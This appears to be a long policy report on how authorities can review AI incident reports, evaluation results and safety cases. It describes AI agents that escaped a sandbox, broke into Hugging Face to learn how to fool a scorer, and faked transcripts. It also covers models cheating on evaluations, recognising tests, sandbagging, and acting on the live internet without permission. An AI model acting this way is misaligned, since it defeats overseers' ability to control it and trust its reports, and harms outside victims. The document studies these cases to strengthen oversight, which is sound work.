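The investigators' experience suggests what such a request should cover. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought* (the working notes that a model writes before it acts). Most of the transcripts lacked small parts of the agent's activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had faked part of the record to make it appear that they had run a different command. All the fakes that the investigators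 found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

An office should ask for records that the model could not have altered, such as network logs on a separate system, and compare them with the transcripts. It should also ask the developer to keep the model's weights, because nobody can rerun the event without them. OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of the internal model. The investigators couldn't query that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

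It isn't clear that Cal OES could compel any of this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presumably can, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that he has announced an investigation of the hack.

### Questioning the developer

An office would have learned very little here from the four items in a state incident report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what officials would need to know instead. They wrote in July, when almost none of that information was public. The table gives some of their questions with the answers available by the end of August, including points that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, took from OpenAI's longer technical report.

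| Question | Answer by the end of August | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How did the company detect the breach? | An alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials, eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Had it seen anything similar before? | Yes, in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was | OpenAI |
| What had it told the agents to do? | To use one specified flaw in each program, or fail the task; OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt | Wijk and colleagues; Forlini |
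| Were safeguards weaker than in public products? | Yes, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking | Wijk and colleagues |
| How soon did it tell the victim? | By the day after it made the connection | OpenAI |
| Had it secured the test environment adequately? | OpenAI concedes that early signals could have triggered an earlier response; the outside investigators agreed not to examine its safeguards | Forlini; Wijk and colleagues |

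An office should press the company hardest about the earlier warning. Better sandboxes won't fix the problem if staff notice a danger and the people in charge don't hear of it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened. An official could ask whom the late-May team told, and what the company has changed so that the next such warning reaches the people in charge.

### Whom to alert

OpenAI itself notified Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the package server, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. But a developer can easily overlook someone who needs a warning, so an authority that reviews the report should check the list of those notified.

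The owner of an affected system should be told at once, without waiting for any authority's review. The Australian Medicare portal case suggests why. OpenAI's systems gained access to the portal on 18 June. The company learned of this in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after finding out. A state office in California has no obvious reason to consider notifying Australia, so a developer that reports only at home can leave a foreign government unaware that its systems were accessed.

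The most useful follow-up is probably to warn other developers. Anthropic already had evidence of its own break-ins in its records, but seems to have needed OpenAI's announcement to prompt it to look. An authority could prompt developers with a short notice that names no company. For example, it could tell them that agents in hacking tests have used a shared package server to talk to each other and get online, and ask them to check their own servers.

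### Finding the cause

The first account of a motive can be wrong, as OpenAI's was in July when it said the models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents had read the paper behind ExploitGym, so they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

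They were mistaken about the scorer, too. OpenAI's version didn't check the method at all, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

An authority that had closed the file in July might have recommended hiding the answers better, but the later findings point to a different remedy. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many were impossible to solve as set. An agent with a huge budget, an impossible task and no accepted way to give up will look for other routes, and OpenAI now lists the lack of a safe way to quit among the causes.

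The outside investigation added a lot to OpenAI's account. It corrected the motive, showed the extent of the tampering with transcripts, and described how one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. In deciding how far to rely on it, an authority could have considered that the investigators took no payment and that OpenAI let them read over a thousand unredacted transcripts and question nine of its researchers.

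But OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May, the Medicare access and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it did remove some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators had six days on site, too few to read so many transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also drew on their work for its own report, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

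Their brief also left out how the behaviour arose in training. So that investigators can find this out, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier instances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An authority that can't do these things should state how confident it is in its finding and what evidence would change that finding.

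EU Regulation 376/2014 sets deadlines for follow-up in aviation. An airline that identifies a safety risk from an occurrence must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the first internal report and, in principle, its final results within three months. Under the same deadlines, counted from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to send preliminary results by 19 August and final results by 20 October. It published its technical report on 26 August, so a similar rule for AI looks feasible even for an incident this complicated.

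### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the definition the hack didn't meet.

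Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the break-in injured nobody. The legislators chose this limit. An analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the amendments to the bill, one that narrowed certain categories to events that result in harm. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It has three elements, and all of them are arguable:

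- *The event must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.* KQED takes the law to exclude the type of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task and not an attack on a real company. The wording favours them.
- *The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer.* In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The faked transcripts have since made this much easier to argue. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool a scorer and showed no interest in fooling people, but the scorer was OpenAI's check on their work.
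- *The event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this the hardest to satisfy, because the harm was so far from 50 casualties or a billion dollars. On the other side, OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can get around technical controls.

Snow's conclusion is defensible on the last element, but he announced it 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of deception. An office should mark such an early finding as provisional and set a date to review it again.

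The public knows only in outline what OpenAI told European authorities. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. If that's right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of making the connection. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office. Neither account establishes that OpenAI sent a formal serious incident report.

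The formal report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September concerned another event. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers, using it as a message board, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The Commission wouldn't give the date of the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known of the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

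Whether OpenAI was legally required to report the Hugging Face break-in is disputed. Herbosch argues that it was. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as tied to market access. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the break-in affected Hugging Face's real servers. But the act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well.

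OpenAI probably had no duty to report for the internal model, but arguably had one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents took part in the intrusion, and the exemption didn't cover Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the European market by 11 July. The incident would also have to count as serious, most plausibly because of serious harm to property. If OpenAI did have to report, the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have run out on 25 July.

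### Near misses and events in testing

The break-in had a precursor that no authority heard about. On 26 May, an agent in training exploited a server to get online. If California had required OpenAI to report this within 15 days, the report would have arrived by about 10 June, eight days before the Medicare access and a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Cal OES would probably not have seen a danger that OpenAI's own leaders missed, but the duty to report would still have helped. Somebody senior has to approve a filing to a public authority, so the team's observation would have reached the people who later restarted the tests without understanding it.

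Arnold and Llerena also argue, more generally, that under the present definition a developer must know that an event involved deception and raised catastrophic risk before it has to report. Often nobody can know this without an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

The main objection to requiring a report each time a model misbehaves in testing is the volume of reports. Models cheat on tests all the time, usually by simple shortcuts such as finding the answer on a public website, so a duty to report each instance would overwhelm any office. Tests are also meant to provoke failures, and a developer that must report each one has a reason to test less or look less closely.

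A rule about boundaries would avoid most of this. The developer would report whenever a model gets around a control and reaches a system outside the test, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would file one report per cause, however many agents were involved. It would send a short notice at once and the details later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where a full report would interfere with the repair. Failures that stay inside the sandbox would go into the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. That shouldn't be much extra work for companies that have signed the EU code. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that they already have to consider near misses in their own risk assessments.

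This rule would have covered the May event and the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also have covered the Medicare access if the systems got past a control to reach the portal, and the wiki incident if the agents weren't supposed to be online.

OpenAI has proposed something narrower. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The May event might not count, because the agent bypassed OpenAI's own controls. The wiki incident probably wouldn't count either, since a public wiki holds little confidential information. The wording Engadget quotes requires monitoring, which is of little use to an authority unless developers must also report what they find.

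### Can a report be used against its author?

In Europe, the Commission can use an incident report against the company that filed it. Its reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, and the EU code has a similar line. The Commission therefore can't treat filing itself as a confession, but the template's statement doesn't stop it from using the facts in the report. Since August, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

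Aviation goes further. In the United States, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalize pilots, may not use the report in enforcement. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still make a finding against the pilot, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected. Regulation 376/2014 similarly bars European governments from bringing proceedings over unintended breaches that they know of only through a report, subject to their criminal law. It does not protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

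These protections exist because the pilot may be the only person who knows that something went wrong. The same can be true of an AI developer. KQED asks how often models have escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it, and nobody outside those companies can answer. Bringing even a few such cases to light might justify granting immunity, even if it meant losing a good deal of enforcement.

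The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, though, because aviation mainly protects individuals, who could lose their licence and livelihood over a slip. A frontier developer is a company that chose its safeguards, and resuming testing after a security incident is a business decision. Immunity would let it take the risk, report the result and face no penalty, while a victim such as Hugging Face suffers the harm. NASA can also keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, which is impossible with a handful of developers. And a company already legally required to report needs less of a reward for doing so. In California it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for not reporting, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

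Part of the disagreement is about what reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that published proposals have different and even conflicting goals. An authority should grant immunity generously if it mainly wants to learn from incidents, but refuse it if it mainly wants to hold companies to account.

A compromise would treat employees and companies differently. Employees who report a mistake would get aviation-style protection, which might have helped the late-May observation reach more people. The company would get no immunity for what it did, but the authority would reduce its penalty if it reported promptly and completely, and increase it if the report was late or misleading. Lawyers will object, correctly, that the report still shows the authority where to look, and some companies will write less candidly as a result. That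 loss of candor seems acceptable if the authority can ask questions and check the answers against logs, but much less so if it can only read what it receives.

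## How can a reviewer check evaluation results?

Checking a developer's answers against logs matters as much for evaluation results as for incidents. An authority usually receives an evaluation result as a number, such as 0 tasks solved out of 20. The number doesn't show whether the model was weak, badly prompted or refusing to try. Working out which it was will mostly be the job of the EU's AI Office, because the state offices receive so few evaluation results.

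### What a reviewer needs besides the score

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out what nine countries and the European Union say outside evaluators should record when they test a model. A reviewer can turn most of this guidance into a checklist.

| What to ask for | Why the score means little without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and the company that ran it | Another version may behave differently, and some providers run the same model in a cut-down form |
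| Which safeguards were on | A refusal looks like a failure, although a user who gets around the safeguard meets the full capability |
| The effort spent on elicitation | Poor prompts or a small budget make a capable model look weak |
| The number of tasks, and of attempts at each | With few attempts, luck can explain the result |
| The scoring rule, and who or what applied it | The same runs can produce very different scores |
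| How humans do on the same tasks | A score of 10% could be poor or outstanding |
| Who ran the test, and on what terms | The tester may have an interest in the result |

A developer should report scores with the safeguards on and with them off. Scores with the safeguards on show the reviewer what an ordinary customer can get from the model, and scores with them off show what a thief who copied the weights could get.

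Elicitation is harder to check, because testers can always try another prompt. The International Network advises them to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. Using the same tasks for both can inflate the score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, though, the developer benefits from a low score, so a reviewer should worry more about testers who gave up early. The reviewer should check whether the score was still rising when they stopped, because if it was, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

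The scoring rule includes how testers combine repeated attempts. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, its average score is 10%, but a tester who gives it ten tries and counts any success will report about 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Both figures are correct, but the second better reflects the risk if an attacker can keep trying.

Every score also needs a margin of error. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The post also advises evaluators to keep some material from the public, such as questions about building weapons, but to consider sharing it with governments under suitable controls. Sensitivity is therefore a weak reason for a developer to withhold a description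 of its test from an authority that can store the material safely.

The international guidance covers only automatically scored tests, mainly of capability. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. The missing tests are the ones most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, so a reviewer should treat the checklist as a minimum.

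### What zero successes can rule out

The reasoning behind the 1.5% limit in the toy safety case works for any number of independent attempts. If all *n* of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3 divided by *n*, which a reviewer can work out in their head.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
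|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model's true success rate is 1%, somebody who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. So a developer that reports 300 failed attempts hasn't ruled out a success rate at which an attacker who tried another 300 times would probably succeed. Software that automates the attempts might finish them in an afternoon. The reviewer should compare the number of attempts in the test with the number that a determined user could make.

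The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten tasks. The reviewer would learn a lot about those ten tasks, but the sample size for estimating what share of similar tasks the model could solve would be ten, and the upper bound would rise to 26%. A developer that reports "0 out of 300" should say how many different tasks that covers.

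The bound doesn't correct for weak elicitation, however many attempts the testers make.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates of the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

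| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

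A smaller invented example shows how much the score depends on how the tester counts cheating. A model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester drops the six cheating runs, the score is 50%, based on only four results.

The right way to score cheating depends on what the authority wants to know. Counting it as failure measures how often the model did the task as set, but understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly with the loophole closed. In a hacking test, this rule can be misleading because breaking into the scoring system also demonstrates hacking ability.

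A reviewer who receives a result like this should ask:

- How many attempts did the testers flag as cheating, on which tasks, and how did they look for it?
- What is the score under each of the three rules?
- What exactly did the instructions forbid? METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.
- Did the testers close the loophole and try again?
- If the score was unusable, what does the conclusion rest on?

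The last question matters in Sol's case. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model doesn't reach even the lower "High" threshold. A reviewer shouldn't count METR's conclusion as confirmation of that claim.

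Sol isn't the only model that cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests and found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these rates as lower bounds, since its monitoring software may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they often didn't admit to it and said it was wrong less than half the time.

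### Models that recognise a test

Testers use a model's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that prediction less reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, underperform on purpose, or misbehave because it can tell that the situation is simulated.

Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see sabotage in only 1% of runs on average, and could easily run 100 tests without seeing any. With more runs, they could estimate that 1% more precisely, but it would still be far below the 10% rate on real tasks. If the model recognised every test, they would never see sabotage, however many tests they ran.

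Researchers measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which is which. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models this way in *EvalDetectBench* and got scores between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. They also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

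The two studies can't show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026, because they used different transcripts and questions. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the "real use" transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and could change the ranking of the models.

Another measure is how often a model says, without being asked, that it thinks it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rate is only weak evidence that a model doesn't recognise tests, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time and may still recognise them.

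A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. But there is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In experiments that they cite, a model's safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals that correspond to evaluation awareness. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, replicated the basic finding on 37 open models. They warn that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

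*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has the chance to sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage by any model in tests of this kind, but it also found that the models, when prompted, could reliably tell such tests from harmless real use. The result is still useful because it rules out a model that sabotages research whether or not it is being tested, but it does much less to rule out one that behaves only when tested.

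A reviewer should ask how often the model mentioned being in a test, and whether it behaved differently in the runs where it did. Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Even with this information, a reviewer can't be sure the model would behave the same way outside a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, since those models may have learned to hide it. It thinks tests before release can't settle whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

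### Reading, inspecting and re-running

A reviewer can check a result by reading the developer's report, inspecting the records of the runs, or running the test again. The times in the table are rough guesses for one important test.

| Method | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | A day or two for one specialist | Missing settings, too few attempts, conclusions broader than the test | Faulty runs behind a tidy number; results that the developer left out |
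| Inspecting logs and transcripts | One to several weeks, plus software for searching them | Cheating, refusals counted as failures, broken tasks, harmful steps on the way to a pass | Altered or missing records; abilities that the testers never drew out |
| Re-running the test | Weeks or months, plus computing power, access to the model and a secure network | Results that nobody can reproduce; weak elicitation | A model that recognises the test; differences between the model supplied and the one in use |

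Within an hour, a specialist reading the report against the checklist can spot a missing safeguard setting or a claim that a model "cannot" do something based on only 20 attempts. But the developer chose what to put in the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely allows outsiders to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A confidential filing may contain more detail, but the same concern applies.

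Logs let the reviewer see what happened in each run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems that a pass-or-fail result can hide. A shortcut or a fault in the test may have raised or lowered the score. The software around the agent may have limited its performance, so that the score doesn't predict how useful the agent would be in practice. Or the agent may have passed while doing something dangerous.

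AISI's evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A reviewer who can't read them all can read a random sample, but as with zero successes in an evaluation, finding no problems in a small sample doesn't show that there are none. AISI caught Sol cheating in 12.6% of runs, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the EU code's minimum of five random samples has only a 49% chance of including a case of cheating (1 − 0.874⁵ ≈ 0.49). Reaching 95% takes 23 samples, so the AI Office should ask for more than the minimum for any important result.

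Those samples have to cover the whole run. If the developer sends only the prompt and the final answer, the reviewer won't see how the model got there. Software can search the remaining logs, but somebody first has to compare its findings with a human reader's on a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes using log analysis to look for faults in a test before interpreting its scores, and reviewers should work in the same order. As with incidents, reviewers also need some records that the model couldn't edit.

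Re-running a whole test is expensive, but a reviewer can refute a claim with a small re-run. Suppose a developer reports 200 failures and no successes, so the success rate is probably below 1.5%. The reviewer makes ten attempts with better prompts, and two succeed. At a rate of 1.5%, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so either the developer's testers didn't elicit the model's full ability or the two tests differ in some important way. If all ten attempts had failed, the result would have added almost no support to the developer's claim.

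It makes sense for a reviewer to read every report, inspect the logs for the few results that a safety argument depends on, and re-run a test when its result is surprising or close to a threshold. These three checks together wouldn't expose every deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

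### Testing by governments

AISI already tests frontier models itself. It manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. These reviews take time, and AISI warns that pressure to move fast may make it hard for outside testers to do them properly. Governments can also share the work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI reports that the model performed worse than the leading closed American models.

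The European Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment, a German trade news site that relays a report by Heise. The Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the plan, but wouldn't give details or say which models it has in mind. The Commission says its AI Office has already taken part in a joint exercise in which several governments tested how agents handle cybersecurity, fraud and sensitive information. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces an article, co-written by the AI Office, on how tests can provide meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on developers.

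Government testing can cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI had run one task 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent had acted on the live internet without permission, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In an earlier case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, which led a model to run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

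If a specialist institute can lose control of a test in this way, an emergency-management office shouldn't attempt one alone. It could instead choose a few tasks on the day and watch the developer run them. This is weaker than a test in a government laboratory, because the developer would control the computers and could supply a different model from the one it sells. But the developer couldn't prepare for the specific tasks or leave out bad runs, and the office would need a few days and one good specialist instead of a secure laboratory.

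## How is a safety case reviewed?

Even a test that an official has watched only shows what a model did on that day. The argument built on such results can fail even if every test behind it was sound. A review of the argument has six steps:

1. Fix the scope of the claim.
2. Check whether the claim would follow if every premise were true.
3. Compare each premise with its evidence.
4. Look for defeaters.
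5. Judge how much confidence remains.
6. Write findings that the developer must answer.

The first two steps take one careful reader a few days. If the claim is vague or doesn't follow from the premises, the authority can send the case back before spending weeks reviewing logs.

### The toy case under review

The toy safety case used four premises to argue that a model, M, can't take over a defended company network without human help in the next twelve months.

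The reviewer first asks what the terms in the claim mean. Does M include the web browser and long-term memory that customers can attach to it? Does a customer who types "keep going" twenty times count as human help? Suppose the developer replies that M means the model with the developer's own agent software, and that any instruction after the first counts as help. The claim is now clear, but it doesn't cover a criminal who works alongside M, which is probably the more common danger. The reviewer should record this omission so that nobody later treats the safety case as covering that danger.

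To test the logic, the reviewer assumes all four premises are true and looks for a case where the claim is still false. The developer built its test to resemble a typical company network. Many defended networks are weaker than that, so M could fail the test and still take over one of them. Premise 2, that the test is no harder than taking over a real network, therefore has to hold for the weakest network that counts as defended. The developer should also replace "can't" with the 1.5% limit calculated earlier.

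Next come the premises themselves.

| Premise | Evidence offered | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every attack includes the step | A study of past attacks; interviews | The attackers were human. Could M take a route that people don't, such as logging straight into an administrator's cloud account? |
| 2. The test is no harder than reality | A comparison with real networks; times for human professionals | How did the developer choose the networks? |
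| 3. M failed 200 times | Report, scripts and transcripts | Do the logs match the report? |
| 4. Nothing would change the result | A log of what the testers tried; an outside report; a forecast | How well did the developer's earlier forecasts of this kind turn out? |

Some defeaters show that a premise is false. Others, which are easier to miss, do not refute a premise but show that the evidence would look the same whether or not the claim was true. For example, if M recognises tests and underperforms in them, the developer would see 200 failures whether or not M was dangerous. To find this kind of defeater, a reviewer can ask what the developer would have seen, for each piece of evidence, if the claim were false.

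A finding should be specific enough that the developer can't answer it with general reassurance. For example, "The evidence on elicitation is weak" is too vague. The reviewer could instead ask how many of the 200 failures were refusals, tell the developer to repeat those attempts with a version of M that doesn't refuse, and keep premise 4 open until the developer has done so. The developer can then supply the evidence, narrow the claim, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. It might narrow the claim to say that, for the next three months, M with the developer's own software will succeed in fewer than 1.5% of attempts on networks like those in the test. The evidence might support this weaker claim.

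### How doubt adds up

Suppose the reviewer ends up 90% confident in each of the four premises. The argument works only if all four are true. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence that they are is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

If a safety case depends on four premises and a reviewer is 90% confident in each, the reviewer can be about 66% confident that all four are true, provided the doubts are independent. But the doubts may be related. If they all concern the same circumstances, the premises are all true or all false, and confidence in the whole set is 90%. If the doubts never overlap, the four 10% doubts add up to 40%, which leaves 60%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can therefore guarantee only 60%. With ten premises at 90% each, confidence falls to 35% if the doubts are independent, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. To guarantee 90% with four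 premises, the reviewer would need 97.5% confidence in each.

A figure of 66% means there is a 34% chance that the argument fails to support the claim, not a 34% chance that M can take over networks, since a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails. The chance of a failed argument matters a great deal when the tolerable risk is tiny. Suppose a sound argument would limit the yearly risk of a catastrophe to the target of one in ten million, but the risk could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The chance that it is wrong then contributes 0.34 × 0.001 = 0.00034 to the yearly risk, which is 3,400 times the target. Nearly all of the risk comes from possible mistakes in the argument, so a more precise calculation within it won't help.

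Separate lines of evidence for the *same* claim can raise confidence instead. For example, in the contents list of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that pervades a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. Each sub-claim alone only reaches "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any of them.

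A safety case can legitimately combine several imperfect checks. If a misaligned model would pass each of four checks half the time, and the checks were independent, it would pass all four about 6% of the time. If the checks fail for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 50%. A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a reason, because the evidence from earlier models presumably also came partly from tests. The reviewer should ask which single failure would undermine several lines of evidence at once.

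### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the argument as if a company had used it to justify deployment (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case.

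The reviewers had DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the *model card* (a summary published with the model). Before the project began, DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim, and near the end it could comment on a draft.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and *situational awareness*, which is an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. It also argues that Gemini lacks at least one of them. If both claims are right, a misaligned Gemini could not cause severe harm. DeepMind has to show only that one ability is missing, which is easier than showing that both are. Someone who was 80% sure that Gemini lacked stealth and 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness could be 96% sure that it lacked at least one, if the two doubts were independent. But a model that deliberately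 underperformed could fail both sets of tests, and the second set would then add little evidence.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the most confident colleague. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, made its own list of ways a model inside the company could do severe harm, and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that DeepMind's case doesn't justify deployment. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of writers who want to show that it is safe.

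They found problems at every level:

- DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the paper. The reviewers had to use their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
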